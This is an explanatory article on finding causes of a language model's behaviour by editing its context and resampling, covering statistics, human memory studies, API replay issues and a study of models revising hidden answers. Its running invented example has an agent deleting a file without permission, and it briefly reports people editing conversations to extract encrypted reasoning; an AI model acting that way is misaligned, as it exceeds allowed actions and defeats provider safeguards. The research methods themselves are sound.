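# Editing a language model's context to find the causes of its behaviour

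## What control over a model's context allows that experiments on people do not

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. To find out why a model did something, a researcher can keep the weights the same, change the text and run the model again. They might delete an earlier message, attribute it to someone else, or restart the model partway through its reasoning. If the behaviour changes and nothing else did, the altered text helped cause it. Such an experiment can show, for instance, whether a model abandoned an answer because a user objected or would have abandoned it anyway. People are harder to study this way because their experience of the first trial can affect their behaviour in the second.

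### Contexts, turns and sampling

Models process text as tokens. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, describes a token as anything from a single character to a full word. The network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end and repeats. The context is all the text the model has at that moment: the developer's instructions, earlier messages, documents, results from tools such as a search engine, and whatever the model has written so far.

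The draw is random, and a setting, the temperature, controls how random. If only two tokens a and b are in play, with scores s(a) and s(b), the probability of a at temperature T is

e^(s(a)/T) / (e^(s(a)/T) + e^(s(b)/T)).

When token *a* scores one point higher than the only other candidate, the software draws it 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost every time near temperature zero. A run is one complete sampled response or sequence of actions. Two runs from the same context can end quite differently, sometimes because an unlikely token near the start changed what followed.

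A model receives a conversation as one long string. Markers divide the string into turns, each labelled with a role: user, assistant (the model) or tool. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer or action that becomes context for every later token.

A model's context is entirely text, so anyone who controls it can also write in the assistant's turn. Text that someone else puts there is called a prefill. The model may continue the prefill, as when a researcher opens the reply with "My answer is:", or it may be asked to explain it in a later turn. The network has no separate record of which tokens it produced, so the only evidence of authorship in the context is the role label and any clues in the wording.

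Running a model does not change its weights. The intermediate numbers it computes depend on the text, and the same text will produce them again. A fresh context therefore holds nothing from the previous trial. When a chat service uses details from a user's earlier conversation, its software has saved notes and pasted them into the context, where a researcher with access can read or remove them. Deliberately editing the context in this way tests whether the model's behaviour changes with the text.

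### The outcome nobody observes

The statistician Paul Holland gave a well-known account of why comparisons like this are so hard elsewhere. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from a unit, which might be a person, a plot of land or a piece of laboratory equipment, and two conditions, a treatment and a control. The unit has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result if it gets the treatment and Y(0) the result if it gets the control (his own symbols are Y with a subscript t or c). The effect of the treatment on that unit is

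Y(1) − Y(0).

But the unit gets only one condition, so the experimenter sees one of the two numbers and cannot observe the difference between them. He called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, if a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test, nobody can find out how that child would have scored after a year of the standard programme.

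Under this definition, an effect is always relative to an alternative. Deleting a sentence and replacing it with a bland one of the same length are different treatments, so they may lead to different conclusions about the original sentence. The definition also runs from cause to effect, while someone with a strange transcript usually wants to work back from the behaviour to its cause. They can use edits to test only the causes they think to try. Finally, Holland counts something as a cause only if it could have been different for the unit in question. An edit holds the weights fixed, so it measures what a piece of text does to this model, not what in training made the model respond that way.

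Holland describes several ways around the problem, each of which replaces the missing number with an assumption. An experimenter can expose the same unit first to the control and then to the treatment. This assumes temporal stability, meaning that the response to the control doesn't depend on when it is given, and causal transience, meaning that the first exposure and its measurement don't leave a lasting change in the unit. A light switch meets both conditions well enough that flicking it shows what it does, unless the light has been going on and off by itself. An experimenter can also use two units and assume they are similar enough for one to stand in for the other, which Holland calls unit homogeneity. Laboratory scientists try to make this assumption plausible by preparing the units carefully, but they can never prove it.

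When none of that is plausible, researchers can assign the treatment at random. The difference between the group averages then estimates E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the average effect over the population. The effect on any one person stays unknown, and if effects vary widely, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to the person one cares about.

When the unit is a particular model with a particular context, fixed weights give the same probabilities each time, so temporal stability holds by construction, apart from small numerical differences between machines and changes that a provider makes to the model. Causal transience also holds, because a run doesn't change the weights or the next context. Copies of a context match character for character, so they are more homogeneous than any pair of twins. Randomisation is mostly unnecessary when a researcher compares a context with its edited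 version, because every context can receive both conditions.

Only exact copies of a context are homogeneous, though. Lin notes that models can respond very differently to trivial changes of wording that human readers would tolerate, so two requests that look interchangeable may not be. To draw conclusions about requests for medical advice in general, a researcher must still average over many of them, as an experiment on people averages over many people. But the researcher has a big advantage, because they can also estimate the effect on each request separately and see how much it varies.

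A model also returns more than the fourth-grader does. The child produces one score, whereas a context produces a probability distribution, which repeated runs bring into view. Write c for the original context and c′ for the edited one, and let Y be 1 if a run shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The effect of the edit is

P(Y = 1 | c′) − P(Y = 1 | c).

In a made-up example, suppose a model deletes a file without permission in 30 of 100 runs, and in 10 of 100 after the researcher removes a line about a deadline from its context. The estimated drop is 20 percentage points, and it applies only to this context. When the answer is a single token, the researcher doesn't need to sample. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, computed a model's confidence in options "a" and "b" directly from its scores for the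 token after "My answer is:".

The fundamental problem still applies to single runs. Nobody can tell which of the 30 runs that deleted the file would have kept it without the deadline, because each run is one draw and we never observe that same draw without the deadline. This hardly matters for questions about a model's tendencies, since a tendency is a probability, but the best available answer about one incident is something like "the deadline made this about three times as likely".

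### Asking the same question twice

One question in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. To find out whether a hint changes people's answers, a researcher could ask someone this question without the hint, then ask it again with the hint ten minutes later.

When asked again, the person may remember saying 25.3 and repeat it to avoid looking inconsistent. They have also had practice and ten minutes to think about where the place could be, so their answer might have improved without the hint. Being asked twice also suggests to them that the hint is being tested, and some people will then resist it while others go along with it. Giving the hint first doesn't help, because people can't unhear it. Waiting a month would weaken the memory, but it would also give the person time to look at a map. These carry-over effects, in which one trial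 alters the next, violate causal transience. The usual remedy is to give the hint to a randomly chosen half of the participants and measure only the average effect.

A researcher can give a model a question in one context and the same question with a hint in another, and neither context contains any trace of the other. Kumaran and colleagues put each of 2,000 questions to Google's Gemma 3 12B once in each of 36 conditions, and the model began each of the 72,000 trials with no memory of the others. This also let them measure the model's confidence in an answer without leaving it any memory of having given one, "something impossible in human participants". A researcher who wants to study how a first answer influences a second can paste the first into the context as another experimental treatment.

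Starting each trial in a fresh context prevents suspicion about the experiment's purpose from building up across trials, but it doesn't remove clues within the trial itself. If a contrived scenario looks like a test on first reading, it will look like one in every later trial too.

### The nearest experiments on people

Experiments on people can do some of this. Psychologists have altered people's evidence about their own choices and studied patients who cannot remember choosing. Doctors have drugs that stop memories from forming.

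Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Counting every later report of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26%. In the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones for real choices. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with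 jam and tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

This swap edits what a person takes to be their own past behaviour, and it is the closest thing in psychology to rewriting the assistant's turn. However, the person's memory of the original choice remains, and some of the explanations in the face experiment described the face the person had actually picked. People who caught one swap also became suspicious and watched for others, so Johansson and colleagues had to discard every trial after a detection to get a clean detection rate. Three swaps per person is a small sample, and the experimenter cannot return to the moment of choice and hand over the right photograph to see what the person would have said.

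Studies of people with amnesia can test what happens without the memory that choice blindness leaves in place. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested 12 patients who could barely form new conscious memories and 12 people of similar age. Everyone ranked 15 art prints, chose between two pairs, and ranked all 15 again. In this kind of experiment, people tend to raise their ranking of what they chose and lower their ranking of what they rejected. The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened by 1.98 places in the comparison group and by 2.33 among the patients, although the patients were at chance in recalling which prints they had chosen (44% correct, against 91% in the comparison group). Prints that had not been part of the choice hardly moved.

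This result seems to show that removing a person's memory of a choice does not remove the choice's effect on them. Lieberman and colleagues allowed that the preferences might have shifted at the moment of choice, while the patients still had it in mind. If so, people differ sharply from models in this respect. Forgetting an event does not undo its effects on a person, whereas deleting a turn from a model's context removes all its influence on later text, provided the later text is deleted too.

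Later work has cast doubt on this finding because ratings are noisy. If someone ranks two prints about equally and then picks one, they probably liked that one slightly more all along, and their next ranking will move towards this true preference without any change of mind. Chen and Risen identified this artefact in 2010. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pointed out that the shift appears even when people rate everything twice before choosing, so results like those from the amnesic patients can arise with no real change in preference.

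*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) added the missing control. Twelve patients with a milder amnesia rated holiday destinations, chose between ones they had rated alike, and rated them again. For half the pairs, they chose only after both ratings, so the choice could not have affected the ratings. The patients' ratings spread apart strongly after a choice, much as in the earlier study. But for choices they had forgotten, the spread was no larger than in the control condition, and only remembered choices produced a real shift. The analysis favoured "no effect" for forgotten choices by a factor of 4.4, which is decent but well short of overwhelming evidence. The patients' recall was also close to chance (26.8% against 25%), which made it hard to separate remembered from forgotten choices, although a stricter criterion gave the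 same result. The 2001 experiment is now weak evidence, and it remains unknown whether a choice affects the later preferences of someone with severe amnesia.

Even a perfect memory reset does not prevent the artefact. If a researcher picks contexts because one run from each happened to go badly, the next runs will go better on average even if nobody edits the text.

There is other evidence that an experience can affect people who cannot recall it. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* recounts how Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a profoundly amnesic patient while shaking hers. Afterwards she could not recall it, yet she refused to shake hands and explained that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. Transient global amnesia, a rare episode that lasts six to eight hours on average, looks more like a true reset. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the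 German Society of Neurology*, patients stay awake but hold new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, and they repeatedly ask the same kinds of question about the time and their situation. But experimenters cannot schedule these episodes, and patients are perplexed and troubled during them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how they would behave on an ordinary day.

With drugs, researchers can at least choose when amnesia happens. Wang, Sun and Liang (2020) report in their review, *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain*, that midazolam, a common sedative, blocks the formation of new memories and leaves earlier ones intact. Kaplan and Hunsberger (2023), in *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia*, describe an early study of a related drug, diazepam, in which amnesia peaked two to three minutes after an injection and lasted about an hour. In principle,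 a researcher could ask a sedated volunteer the latitude question, wait for the volunteer to forget the answer, and ask again with the hint.

The volunteer would still differ from one trial to the next. Mild sedation largely spares implicit memory, the kind that kept Claparède's patient from shaking hands. Deep sedation abolishes that too, but by then the brain's response to sound is also failing, so little could be tested. Wang and colleagues add that even mild sedation can impair complex thinking, and that in one study midazolam improved people's performance on a task that requires them to infer an untaught relation from taught ones. The drug therefore affects the volunteer's thinking as well as their memory, and because it wears off over one to two hours, their thinking keeps changing during the session.

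Repeated trials raise a further difficulty, because all of them would take place under the drug. Some memories are easier to recall when the body is in the same state as when they formed. Kaplan and Hunsberger cite an experiment in which rodents given diazepam before both training and testing behaved as if they remembered the training, although other rodent studies found no such effect. If people respond like the rodents in that experiment, the second dose would bring back some of the memories that the first was supposed to erase.

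## Preparing the experiment: an exact replay, a comparison and enough samples

A researcher can return a model to its exact starting point, unlike a sedated volunteer, by supplying the same weights and exactly the same context. This is often difficult because the companies that run the most capable models hide part of the context and change their systems often. The example here is the invented agent from the previous section, which deleted a file without permission. Its instructions mentioned a deadline, and the experiment should test whether that contributed to the deletion.

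### Rebuilding the context

Most providers offer their models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. OpenAI treats each request as independent, so a program continues a conversation by sending all of it again. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers, but by default it keeps single responses for only 30 days. Researchers should therefore save every raw request and its settings themselves.

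A transcript copied from a screen may not match the text the model received. Chat applications add their own instructions and, if a memory feature is on, notes from earlier conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merges consecutive messages from the same role into one turn, and evaluation software sometimes leaves stray formatting tags when it reloads a saved conversation. Anthropic also writes the effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a response, into the prompt, so changing that setting changes the context too.

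The largest gap in most records is the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that developers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. They get a summary written by a different model, or no text at all, plus an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with the next request. OpenAI also keeps its models' reasoning opaque. Google encrypts its models' reasoning, and according to its *Thought signatures*, a Gemini 3 request that involves a tool call fails if the encrypted part is missing. Researchers can therefore replay such reasoning but cannot read or rewrite it.

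A model's earlier reasoning does not always stay in the context. Older Claude models lose the reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives, while Claude Opus 4.5 and newer models keep it. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 leave it out by default, and the GPT-5.6 models include it. Bugs can also remove reasoning. Anthropic described one that kept dropping Claude's earlier reasoning from later requests, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most of their sessions.

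Anthropic now also restricts edits. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, changing the developer's instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message invalidates all the reasoning after it. The API then returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, removes the invalid reasoning and continues. The rule covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For four other recent models, it covers accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule because people were editing conversations to make Claude print its encrypted reasoning, which they could then use to train other models, according to its help article *Preserved thinking*.

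This rule would interfere with the file experiment. If the researcher removes the deadline and the API removes the reasoning, either loss could explain a change in behaviour. The researcher can remove the same reasoning from the unedited context, but then the agent in both conditions lacks its earlier reasoning and may delete files at a different rate. An edit after the last piece of reasoning, for example to the newest tool result, leaves all the reasoning valid. The researcher can also make an early edit and let the model generate all the later turns, although the conversation may then never reach the file.

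A colleague who repeats the experiment from an unlinked account can lose the model's reasoning without noticing. Claude Fable 5.2's encrypted reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, and the API drops it from other accounts' requests without returning an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* therefore advises developers to replay stored conversations through the original account.

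Some models no longer allow certain edits. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject a request that ends with a partly written assistant turn, so a researcher cannot begin the model's reply for it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) met a similar limit with reasoning models in *Self-Attribution Bias*, a study of how models rate their own work. To have these models rate fixed text as if it were their own, the researchers had to put the text in an earlier assistant turn.

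The newest version of Anthropic's API also rejects any request that sets a temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 models accept neither a temperature nor a request for token probabilities while reasoning is on. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a rate from the model's scores, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma, and have to count outcomes over many runs. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they can control the whole string, rewrite the reasoning and save every score. But the result may not apply to the closed model that deleted the file.

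The agent's tools need the same care. A search engine may return different pages today than it did last month, and a file that the agent deleted will be missing. The researcher can paste the results that the agent had already received into the context word for word. To let the agent continue from there, the researcher also needs a copy of the file system as it stood at that moment, and has to restore it before every run. Otherwise one run can delete a file and the next will start without it, a kind of carry-over that also makes experiments on people hard.

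Even the weights can change while a model's name stays the same. In October 2026, Google (2026) began automatically sending requests for its deprecated model Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who ran the original context in September and the edited one in November would have compared two different models. Researchers can guard against this by alternating between the original and edited contexts throughout the experiment. They should also switch off automatic fallbacks. Anthropic, for example, lets developers have an older model answer requests that Claude Fable 5.2 declines, which would replace some of Fable's refusals with the older model's behaviour.

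Finally, identical requests can give tokens slightly different scores. Computers round each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the software picks, even near temperature zero. These differences can prevent someone from reproducing a response word for word, but they should barely affect a rate measured over many runs.

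Before editing anything, the researcher should run the rebuilt context perhaps 50 times. If the agent never deletes the file, the true deletion rate in that context is probably below 6% (with 95% confidence). Either the original deletion was a rare outcome or the replay is missing something, and there is little point in testing edits until the researcher knows which.

### What the experiment estimates

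The effect of an edit is the difference between how often the behaviour occurs with the edited context and with the original. To measure it, the researcher needs a written rule for what counts as the behaviour before the runs begin. For example, the rule might say whether moving a file to the recycle bin counts as deleting it. If another model applies the rule, it should not be told which context produced each response, and a second judge should check its work. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether a model's final answer contradicted text they had inserted, then compared its verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.917, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

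A measured effect is also more reliable than an explanation of it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, which searches transcripts for unexpected behaviour and then has an AI agent edit the prompt, resample the model and measure how the behaviour's rate changes. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error, and the agent concluded that the function's parameter names had caused the error. The researchers use the measured rates as data but do not treat the agent's explanations as ground truth, because they expect many to be incomplete or partly wrong.

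Rates describe how often a model does something in a given context. Someone investigating an incident may instead want to know whether the agent would have kept the file in that particular run if nobody had mentioned a deadline. The rates give only part of the answer. In the invented example, the agent deleted the file in 30% of runs with the deadline and 10% without it. Suppose there is a definite fact about what each run would have done without the deadline. Then out of 100 runs with the deadline, at most 10 of the 30 deletions would have happened anyway, so at least 20 depended on the deadline, and perhaps all 30 did. The probability that a randomly chosen deletion depended on the deadline is therefore between 67% and 100%. More runs would give more precise estimates of the two rates but would not show where in that range the probability lies.

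### Holding the random draws fixed

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) separates two questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl placed on different levels of a hierarchy. The first is what a model produces after an intervention. The second is how a particular text would have read if the model had produced it under that intervention, with the same random draws. A single answer to the second question requires an assumption about the randomness in sampling.

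To define "the same luck", Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the choice of each token with a procedure called Gumbel-max sampling. For every token i, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise, g(i) = −ln(−ln u). It then picks the token with the largest value of

s(i)/T + g(i),

where s(i) is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. Over many draws, this produces exactly the same probabilities as the temperature formula in the previous section. The advantage is that it separates the scores, which depend on the context, from the noise, which does not. To replay a run under an edit, the researcher keeps the noise, computes new scores from the edited context and again picks the largest value.

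Usually nobody has saved the sampling noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it by randomly drawing values that would have produced the observed text. Because many sets of values fit, this gives a range of alternative texts.

Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A and B, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The software draws A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise must produce A again, because A has become more likely relative to B. Under this property, which they call counterfactual stability, the original token can change only if the edit makes another token more likely relative to it.

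Suppose the edit instead changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.3 and 0.7. At temperature 1, the software originally chose A whenever g(A) − g(B) was above ln(0.4/0.6), which happens 60% of the time. After the edit, it chooses A only when the same difference is above ln(0.7/0.3), which happens 30% of the time. So half of the draws that gave A would still give A, whereas a fresh run from the edited context would give A only 30% of the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the original token more likely than a fresh run would. That may be unwelcome if the edit changes the subject and the old token no longer fits.

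The figure of one half also depends on the sampling procedure. Software could instead draw a single number u, uniformly between 0 and 1, and use it in both contexts. In the original context it picks A if u is below 0.6 and B otherwise. In the edited context it picks B if u is below 0.7 and A otherwise. The probabilities are the same as before, but every draw that originally gave A gives B after the edit. The chance that A survives the edit is therefore zero, compared with 50% under Gumbel-max sampling, yet someone who sees only the outputs of separate runs cannot tell the two procedures apart. If the software used Gumbel-max sampling and saved its noise, the replay shows what that software would have produced. Otherwise, the answer depends on an untestable assumption about the sampling procedure.

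The method needs the scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, which in practice means using an open-weight model. After the first changed token, the noise for the fortieth position, for example, is applied to the fortieth token of a different sentence, so in a long run reusing the noise soon stops holding anything meaningful fixed. Averaged over many runs, the method gives the same difference in rates as ordinary resampling, so it is better to measure that difference unless the question is about one particular run.

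### Choosing comparisons

The original transcript is a bad baseline because it is a single run that the researcher picked for its odd behaviour. The baseline should be new runs of the unedited context, with the same settings as the edited runs and the same reasoning included or left out.

A model may behave differently just because someone edited its context. To measure this effect, the researcher also runs a control edit, which is similar in size and position but leaves the suspected cause in place. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 30% of baseline runs, in 10% after the researcher removes the line about the deadline, and in 22% after they instead remove an equally long line about office hours. Removing any line there seems to lower the rate by about 8 percentage points, which leaves about 12 points attributable to the deadline. On Claude models that check for edits, a control edit in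 the same place invalidates the same reasoning as the main edit, so that loss affects both conditions equally.

A control edit can have an effect of its own, so it helps to use several. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same piece of work, presented as either the model's own or a user's. They tried three wordings for the second condition, including "judge this fairly", and the ratings barely changed. This made it less likely that their result depended on the particular wording they chose.

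Researchers can check a result by reversing the edit. If removing the deadline makes deletions rarer, adding one to similar contexts should make them more common. If it doesn't, the deadline may need something else from the original context to have its effect. Researchers can also reverse the content of an edit. In their prefill study, Wang and colleagues inserted text into a model's own turn that argued either for or against the model's usual preference. For example, the inserted text might praise blockbusters when the model normally preferred indie games. In every model they tested, the final answer was more likely to depart from the inserted text when that text opposed the usual preference. The odds of departing, p/(1 − p), were between 6.5 and 32.4 times as high. If the models had rejected all inserted text, the direction of the argument would have mattered much less.

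When there are two suspected causes, the researcher can run four contexts: the original, one without the first cause, one without the second, and one without both. Removing causes only one at a time can miss some of them. For example, if two lines mention the deadline, deleting just one may change nothing, even if the deadline affects the model's behaviour. Khullar and colleagues varied whether the conversation presented a piece of work as the model's own and, separately, whether the model had really produced it. The models were most lenient when both were true, and much less so or not at all when the work came from someone else. If the researchers had tested only other people's work, they might have missed the problem. Testing every combination of ten suspected causes would require 1,024 contexts, because each additional cause doubles the number.

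### How many runs and how many prompts

To plan the number of runs, the researcher has to guess the two rates, p and p′. Two conventions then fix the rest. A significance level of 5% means that an edit with no effect will appear to have one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that an effect of the guessed size will show up 80% of the time. The number of runs needed in each condition is then roughly

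n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p − p′)².

| Rate in the original context | Rate after the edit | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | about 40 |
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 5% | 1% | about 280 |
| 50% | 40% | about 385 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small effects take many samples to detect. CHIVE takes 30 responses per prompt, which gives 80% power to detect a fall from 60% only if the new rate is about 26% or lower. That sample size is reasonable for a system that runs thousands of investigations in search of large effects, but it would miss many moderate effects.

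Detecting an effect takes far fewer runs than measuring it precisely. If 40 runs in each condition give rates of 60% and 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 9 to 51 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate would take about 690 runs in each condition.

All of this concerns a single context. A conclusion about deadlines in general needs many prompts, and its uncertainty has two sources. Suppose there are k prompts with m runs of each in both conditions. The variance of the estimated average effect is

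τ²/k + W/(km),

where τ is how much the true effect varies from prompt to prompt (its standard deviation) and W is the average of p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′). More runs per prompt shrink only the second term.

If τ = 0.2, W = 0.4 and each condition has 1,000 runs, ten prompts with 100 runs each give a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, while 100 prompts with 10 runs each give 2.8. Treating the first design as 1,000 independent observations would give a standard error of about 2 points instead of 6.6. Counting paraphrases of one question as separate questions understates the standard error in the same way. Wang and colleagues wrote seven paraphrases of each question, but used them to select the questions on which a model's preference was stable.

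Picking the edit with the largest measured effect also inflates the estimate of that effect. CHIVE runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. If 15 edits have no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, and each edit and the baseline are run 30 times, the edit that looks best will appear to lower the rate by about 16 points on average, by chance alone. Selecting for significance exaggerates real effects too. If an edit truly lowers a rate from 60% to 50%, an experiment with 40 runs per condition will reach significance only if the observed fall is about 22 points or more, so any significant fall will be at least twice the true one.

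A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but inflates the reported effects more, because only larger estimates pass. The researcher should use the first set of runs to choose an edit, then run that edit and the baseline again and report only the new rates. For the same reason, a researcher who chose a behaviour because it appeared unusually often in 30 responses should measure its baseline rate again in new responses.

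## Hiding or deleting part of the history

The simplest edit is to remove something. In their latitude experiment, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues removed a single letter, the model's own first answer, and measured how much more often its second answer differed from the first. The experiment is a good worked example because the edit is so small, though even this edit is not quite a pure deletion.

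### Hiding one answer

The researchers first recorded Gemma 3 12B's answer to a two-option question and its confidence. They calculated the confidence by dividing the model's scores for "a" and "b" by 3.3 and converting the results to probabilities. They had chosen 3.3 using 40,000 other questions, so that the model's confidence would match how often it was right.

They then built a second context with the same question, Gemma's reply and a new user message. The reply was either the original, such as "My answer is b", or "My answer is xx". In the user message they described a fictitious language model, stated its accuracy and gave its answer, which was the same as Gemma's, the opposite, or also replaced with "xx". They ended the message by inviting Gemma to change its answer.

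Each of the 2,000 questions went through 36 conditions, which combined two ways of displaying the answer, three kinds of advice and six stated accuracies (50% to 100%, in steps of ten). Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The breakdown by advice is more informative than these averages. The last two columns give the gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence calculated with Bayes' rule.

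| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% (implied by the averages) | 0% | 0 points | +21 points |
| Same answer | near 0% | 0% | +5 points | +9 points |
| Opposite answer | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |

For the Bayesian standard, let p be the model's initial confidence in its answer and r the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, confidence should be

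p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should drop to 63%. When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it down to about 37%. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

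So Gemma gave too much weight both to an answer it could see and to disagreement. These errors had opposite effects and largely cancelled when they occurred together, so the excess in the bottom right cell is only 9 points. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, the difference from the Bayesian value was less than 1 point in the same cell, compared with −34 points when the answer was hidden. Someone who had tested that model only in ordinary conversations, where it can always see its earlier answers, might have concluded that it weighed opposing advice almost perfectly.

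Models with similar averages can also behave differently. GPT-4o changed its answer less often when the answer was visible, by 15 percentage points, close to Gemma's 19. But after opposing advice, GPT-4o changed its answer almost as often when it was visible (84%) as when it was hidden (88%). About three quarters of the 15-point difference came from trials without advice, where GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when it was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people. It found that bias towards an initial choice varied greatly with the prompt and with how much of the context was kept, and was sometimes weaker in larger models.

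Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible letter. They used a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and displayed the wrong answer as Gemma's own. Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real one. A model that copied blindly would have kept both equally often. These rates average over all kinds of advice, so we can't tell from them how many of the wrong answers Gemma kept were copied.

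The gap might also arise because text in the context outweighs facts stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put 400 of them, with their latitudes, into the context, so that the evidence was there as well as the earlier answer. The gap remained, with 33.2% when the earlier answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

### What a first choice reveals

In the experiments where people rated things, chose between them and rated them again, noisy ratings alone could make a choice seem to change preferences. Suppose someone's stable liking for two prints is 6 and 5 out of 10, but they happen to rate both 5.5 the first time. They will probably choose the first print because they like it more, and their next ratings will average 6 and 5. On average, the ratings will have moved a point apart, although the person's taste never changed.

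*Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* reports that in Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, ratings spread apart no less for people who chose only after both ratings than for those who followed the usual order. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of the artefact is incorrect as stated. The practical warning still stands, and *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* recommends that researchers stop using the traditional design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies with designs that avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

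The same problem arises when a model repeats an answer. The first answer may have influenced the second, or the model may have sampled both from the same probabilities. If a model choosing between two options picks option b 90% of the time, two independent answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that the model is sticking to its earlier answer.

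The hidden-answer condition controls for what the model was already inclined to answer. Without advice, Gemma repeated its first answer in roughly 88% of trials when that answer was hidden, and in every trial when it was visible. The agreement in the hidden condition can only reflect the model's existing leanings. Both conditions use the same first answers to the same questions, so those leanings can't explain the difference between them. Chen and Risen could not run as clean a control, because a person can't make the same choice both before and after the second rating, so they had to compare different choices.

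The subtraction accounts for random variation only in the comparison between hidden and visible answers. Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma changed its answer more often when its initial confidence was low, including when the answer was hidden and there was no advice. Two independently sampled answers would show the same pattern, because they differ more often when confidence is low, so the finding doesn't show that the model used its earlier confidence.

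### What the "xx" adds

In the visible condition, the user message begins by telling the model that its original answer is visible above. In the hidden condition, it tells the model that "xx" has replaced the answer. The contexts therefore differ both in whether they contain the answer's letter or a strange placeholder, and in what the user message says about it. The sentence in the visible condition draws attention to the answer, and the one in the hidden condition could suggest that something was wrong with the answer.

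The trials without advice give some idea of how much this matters, since nothing in them should change a model's confidence. When the answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence in its first answer did not change, so the placeholder seems harmless for that model. But Gemma 3 27B's fell by 8 points and GPT-4o's by 15. Showing GPT-4o its answer raised its confidence by 14 points, so about half of the 29-point gap between its two conditions comes from the drop when the answer was hidden. The "xx" may have caused that drop, or the first answer may have scored unusually well under the first prompt's wording and lost some of that advantage when the prompt changed.

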